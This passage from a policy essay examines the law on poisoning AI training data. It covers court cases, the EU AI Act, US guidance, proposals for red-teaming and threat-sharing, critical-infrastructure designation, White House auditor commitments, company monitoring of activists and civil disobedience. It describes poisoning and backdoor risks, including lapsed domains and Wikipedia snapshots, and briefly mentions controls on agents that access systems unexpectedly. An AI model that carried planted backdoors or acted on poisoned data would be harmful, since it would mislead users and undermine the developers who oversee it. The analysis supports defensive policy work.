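An American prosecutor would have to show that the owner sent the text intending to cause damage, that the developer had not authorised the damage, and that the damage occurred. A public statement of wanting to damage machine intelligence, such as Poison Fountain's, would help prove intent. Proving damage would be difficult, because nobody has traced a fault in a released model to one website. The defence could also argue that a model that has learned a false fact still works as designed.

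Three older cases suggest how courts might reason:

- In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a British teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court ruled that people who run a mail server consent to receive ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the server. A prosecutor could argue that a crawler's owner likewise consents to receive ordinary pages but not sabotaged ones.
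- In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union had swamped a company with calls and emails. An American appeals court let the company's claim for computer damage go ahead because the messages had made its systems harder to use.
- In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. California's highest court rejected Intel's claim of trespass, since the emails had not harmed its computers and the company was really objecting to what they said.

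The messages in *Lennon* and *Pulte Homes* did harm through their volume. Poisoned text takes up little capacity and does harm through its content, which makes it closer to *Hamidi*. A court could still reasonably decide either way, because Hamidi wanted to persuade the people who read his emails, whereas someone who serves disguised errors to a crawler wants a machine to malfunction.

American law also protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because falsehood alone did not justify punishing speech. Fraud and defamation remain unlawful, so the purpose and effect of a false page would matter more than its falsity.

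| Conduct | Likely legal position | How far courts have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a developer to alter its data | Crime in the US and UK | Well established for other computer systems |
| Corrupting data as an employee | Crime if the employee had no permission to cause the damage | US conviction upheld in a similar case |
| Posting false text on another person's site | Often breaks the site's rules; criminal liability doubtful | Apparently untested as AI poisoning |
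| Serving false text from one's own site | Unclear | Apparently untested |
| Blocking crawlers or altering one's own pictures | Ordinarily lawful | No known case against an artist |

Developers could also sue. Stuff's essay says that interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service. That argument is good against someone who feeds false material to a chatbot through an account, because account holders agree to the terms, but much weaker against a website owner who has never used the company's products. Members of the public could also sue if a poisoned answer hurt them, but they would have to prove where the answer came from.

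### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make AI but does not make it an offence to poison a model. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their makers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with the pretrained models they build on. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028.

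Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 does not mention poisoning, though the Act's preamble lists datasets among the things a developer could secure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. No court has considered what counts as adequate protection against poisoned web text.

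The United States has no federal equivalent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes and theft. This covers an insider who edits a checkpoint, but not an outsider whose text enters the training data through ordinary data collection. Because the law mainly requires disclosure, a developer with weak protections can comply by describing them honestly.

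### Official guidance on data security

The most detailed official advice on poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2025. The agencies advise organisations to choose reliable sources, record provenance, check hashes, sign every approved change to a dataset, limit access to the data and reassess the risks regularly. *AI Data Security* covers both weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues found in 2023, the lapsed domains and the Wikipedia snapshots. The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no data known to be compromised.

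Much of this advice protects data after a developer has collected it, so following it would not catch a false page that was in the data from the start. Certificates have a similar limit, because a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poisoning even when the data is poisoned.

NIST's 2024 supplement to its secure software development framework recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it. Vassilev and colleagues' classification of attacks, also from NIST, gives engineers a common vocabulary but sets no minimum standard.

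None of these documents binds a private developer by itself. The law requires federal agencies to follow some NIST security standards, and agencies can write others into contracts, so a company that sells AI to the government may have to comply with them. A court might also use the guidance to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but this is untested for AI training data.

### The proposals in *AI Integrity*

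Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not pay for enough protection on their own, and that integrity has no framework equivalent to RAND's security levels for theft. They also point to the government's current reliance on AI. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. ARI puts all federal AI contracts over the same period at only $675 million. Both cite a Brookings Institution analysis, but the $4.3 billion figure is higher because potential value includes work the government may never order. ARI's figure is the better guide to spending, though it also rose by almost 150%.

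They make four recommendations, which would apply only to frontier systems.

In red-team exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. These exercises could measure how much planted text gets past a developer's private filters, which outside researchers cannot do. But an agency that found a weakness might prefer to keep it secret and use it against foreign models. The results would probably be classified or commercially confidential, so the public could not verify the companies' improvements. Testing poisoning on a full-size training run would also be very expensive. Companies would more likely test smaller models, which would leave it uncertain, as earlier experiments have, whether the results hold at larger scale.

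**Voluntary NIST frameworks.** NIST would publish concrete technical guidance for protecting a model at every stage from data collection to deployment. Companies tend to use NIST's documents, and a voluntary framework is easier to revise than a law when attacks change. However, careless companies could ignore it and would be less likely than careful ones to adopt it. If the government later made it a condition of government contracts, small companies would suffer most. For example, a hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.05% of OpenAI's revenue at its present rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Limiting the framework to frontier systems, as Banerjee and Aarne do, would spare most small developers, though not a start-up building its first frontier model.

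**A centre for sharing threat information.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where frontier developers and security agencies warn one another about attacks. Banks have had one since 1999. When attackers corrupt a shared component, as they did with LiteLLM, an early warning could keep other companies from installing it. The administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre in July 2025. A company may still hesitate to tell its rivals about an embarrassing breach, and an attacker who broke into the centre would learn about every member's weaknesses. Members would also have information that open projects and foreign developers lacked.

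**Research programmes.** The government's advanced research agencies would hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems that may already be compromised. This would cost little compared with a training run, and published results would help small developers as well as large ones. The proposal's weakness is that such research is slow. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began a programme on detecting backdoors in 2019, and developers still cannot reliably find a trigger they know nothing about.

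The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents a June 2026 executive order as a partnership between government and industry to deploy the best and safest technology quickly. According to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, the order includes a clearinghouse for sharing information and a voluntary review of some models before release. The NSA decides which models qualify for review with a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of early access. That would allow time to look for a backdoor, but the NSA's test measures a model's capabilities and does not check for tampering.

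### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

ARI wants the president to go further and recognise AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water. American law reserves the term for systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. CISA has proposed four conditions for a new sector:

1. Its parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
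2. Disruption would be debilitating.
3. Existing rules do not manage the risks adequately.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the designation.

ARI argues that AI meets all four criteria for the designation. A handful of companies build the models that other industries use, so a flaw in one model could spread into hospitals, banks and software at once, and no company can defend against that alone. The designation would let the government choose a lead agency, decide which organisations belong to the sector and set up regular cooperation with them. It would not by itself create binding security rules for private companies, so ARI also asks Congress to fund security research and let the executive branch set minimum standards.

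The second condition is the hardest to meet. Some of ARI's examples, such as decade-old fraud detection at banks and software that analyses data from sensors on the electricity grid, do not depend on frontier models. ARI also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for businesses, but only 5% had put them into full use. Claude's outage in March 2026 inconvenienced many people without debilitating the country. The case is stronger for the armed forces, which have used AI for targeting in Iran. The overall case will also strengthen as companies hand more of their programming to AI. ARI reports that 51% of professional programmers already used AI tools daily in 2025.

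Designation could also entrench the largest companies, which would have the closest contact with the lead agency and the most influence over standards that smaller rivals would have to meet. A government that considers a company vital may rescue it, as Britain did when it gave Huntingdon Life Sciences a bank account and insurance. Investors who expect a rescue might lend to designated companies at lower interest rates, which would make both sabotage and lawful financial pressure less effective.

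In The American Prospect, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw objects that the designation would give companies more access to federal intelligence and let them influence what agencies regard as a threat. Officials might then treat opponents of data centres as extremists. This concern is reasonable because ARI's broad definition of the sector includes the power plants and transmission lines that serve AI campuses, and residents often object to such plants and lines.

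Experience with pipelines supports part of this argument. After protests against an oil pipeline in North Dakota, several states increased the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure. A 2018 Louisiana law allows up to five years in prison for unauthorised entry to a pipeline site. State laws list their own protected sites, so a federal designation would not automatically extend these penalties to data centres, but it would give state legislators a reason to add data centres to their lists. Congress could reduce the danger by stating that the designation creates no new offences and does not cover lawful protest.

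### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted a separate set of commitments in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

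Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work, and the pledges carry no legal penalty.

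The published commitments do not mention training data, poisoning or sabotage. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That addresses AI agents that misbehave, not people who tamper with them. Such controls could still catch a poisoned agent that tried to run an attacker's command, but they would not help much if poisoning had only made a model less capable.

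The companies could choose to cover more. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the planned controls will extend to cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company could interpret cybersecurity to include its datasets and training code, and an auditor could then check who can change them and whether anyone reviews the changes. It will not be clear whether any company will do this until the companies publish their plans. The six companies do not include cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the buildings an attacker might target.

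### Monitoring of activists

The attacks of 2026 gave AI companies good reason to improve their security, but also caused problems for lawful critics. The protest groups Pause AI and Stop AI faced questions about the April petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home, according to a headline listed in Nolan (2026), *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*.

In September, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He cited job advertisements and a 2025 podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers. One advertisement offered $180,000 to $230,000 for an investigator of threats including terrorism, crime, activism and attacks by foreign states. On the podcast, a manager said the monitoring company Samdesk had given Anthropic about an hour's warning that a protest would start early. Staff then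 took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw, but its managers and spokespeople have described the work elsewhere. A manager said in the podcast that the aim was to move from reacting to incidents to preventing them. In July, the company told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to "catch escalation patterns early". The newspaper found that Anthropic was already tracking several people involved in incidents it had reported to police.

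Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, and Common Dreams repeats the phrase in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The evidence shows only that Anthropic follows protests near its executives, lists activism among the threats it investigates and keeps records on people it considers dangerous. Boguslaw gives no example of the company reporting someone to police for peaceful activism. Still, an investigator told to track activism alongside terrorism may collect information about many people who haven't threatened anyone.

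The San Francisco Standard reported a case that shows how hard the judgement can be. Anthropic told police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw objects that the company accused a user without providing the evidence. But the refusal also protected the user's privacy, and American police can normally seek a warrant for messages they need. If a company wrongly ignored such a message, it could be partly responsible for a death.

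Monitoring large numbers of people for rare violence also produces many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a company watches 100,000 critics, ten of whom will become violent. Its system correctly flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the people it flagged would be harmless. A legal expert quoted by Common Dreams expects the problem to grow, because companies that become "more hated" will feel pressure to report people who should not be targets.

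The First Amendment restrains police and other government bodies but not private companies, so an American company may usually read public posts and keep notes on the people who wrote them. European data protection law is stricter. It treats political opinions as sensitive information that a company can record only in limited circumstances, such as when people have clearly made their opinions public themselves.

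### Civil disobedience in law

Some supporters of poisoning accept that it may be illegal but argue that it can still be right. Stuff's essay quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system, although an illegal one. The essay argues that poisoning may be a just response if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights.

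Most poisoning does not meet the conditions Rawls set for civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described it as public, non-violent and conscientious, and expected protesters to accept the legal consequences, because doing so shows the majority that they respect the law in general. Anonymous poisoners avoid those consequences. Wilkowski adds that taking control of other people's AI applications or breaking their protections would hardly belong to the tradition of civic protest. Other philosophers reject Rawls's conditions, including Candice Delmas, who argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert or disruptive acts can also be justified against serious injustice. On that view, a poisoner would still have to show that the harm to bystanders was proportionate. Stuff's essay concedes that such harm is a significant problem.

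Courts rarely accept protest as a defence for breaking the law. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an American appeals court ruled that protesters cannot claim necessity when the law they break is not the one they object to. That would rule out the defence for someone who broke a computer crime law by poisoning data to protest about copyright or AI policy. British judges have been more willing to consider motives at sentencing. In *R v Jones* (2006), a case about protesters at military bases, Lord Hoffmann wrote that conscientious protesters who act with restraint and accept the penalty can expect some leniency.

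The argument also assumes that poisoning is unlawful. If courts decide that people may serve crawlers whatever they like on their own sites, that kind of poisoning will be ordinary protest and need no special justification, though it may still be irresponsible.

### Separating tampering from dissent

Legislators can avoid punishing opinions by defining offences by conduct. Unauthorised access, damage to someone else's property and serious threats are already crimes whatever the motive. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American courts also protect calls to break the law unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. This usually protects an essay in favour of sabotage, but not a speaker directing a crowd to set fire to a particular building.

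A new offence of data poisoning would be hard to write fairly. If it covered anyone who knowingly published false text that a crawler might collect, it would catch satirists and novelists. Requiring an intention to damage a model would spare them, but would still catch an artist who uses Nightshade to deter copying. Legislators could exempt people who alter only their own work and openly tell crawlers to keep out, since a developer that respected those instructions would never collect the altered work. But the exemption would also protect some people whose real aim was to damage AI.

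Researchers need legal protection because they have to imitate attacks to measure them. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for security research done in good faith and designed to avoid harm. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Congress could put the protection into law for researchers who take precautions like those of Carlini and colleagues, who left the public datasets unaltered and warned the maintainers before publishing. In December 2025, the British government said it was considering a legal defence for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act.

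Companies could apply a similar distinction to their own monitoring. They need to know when a protest will block an entrance, but they can delete most of that information once the protest is over. They could keep records on named individuals only after a threat, an attempted break-in or some other specific act. They could also publish how many people they report to police each year, and an outside auditor could check a sample of those reports without revealing names. This stricter threshold for keeping records would miss some dangerous people who give little warning, so companies would still need guards and secure buildings.
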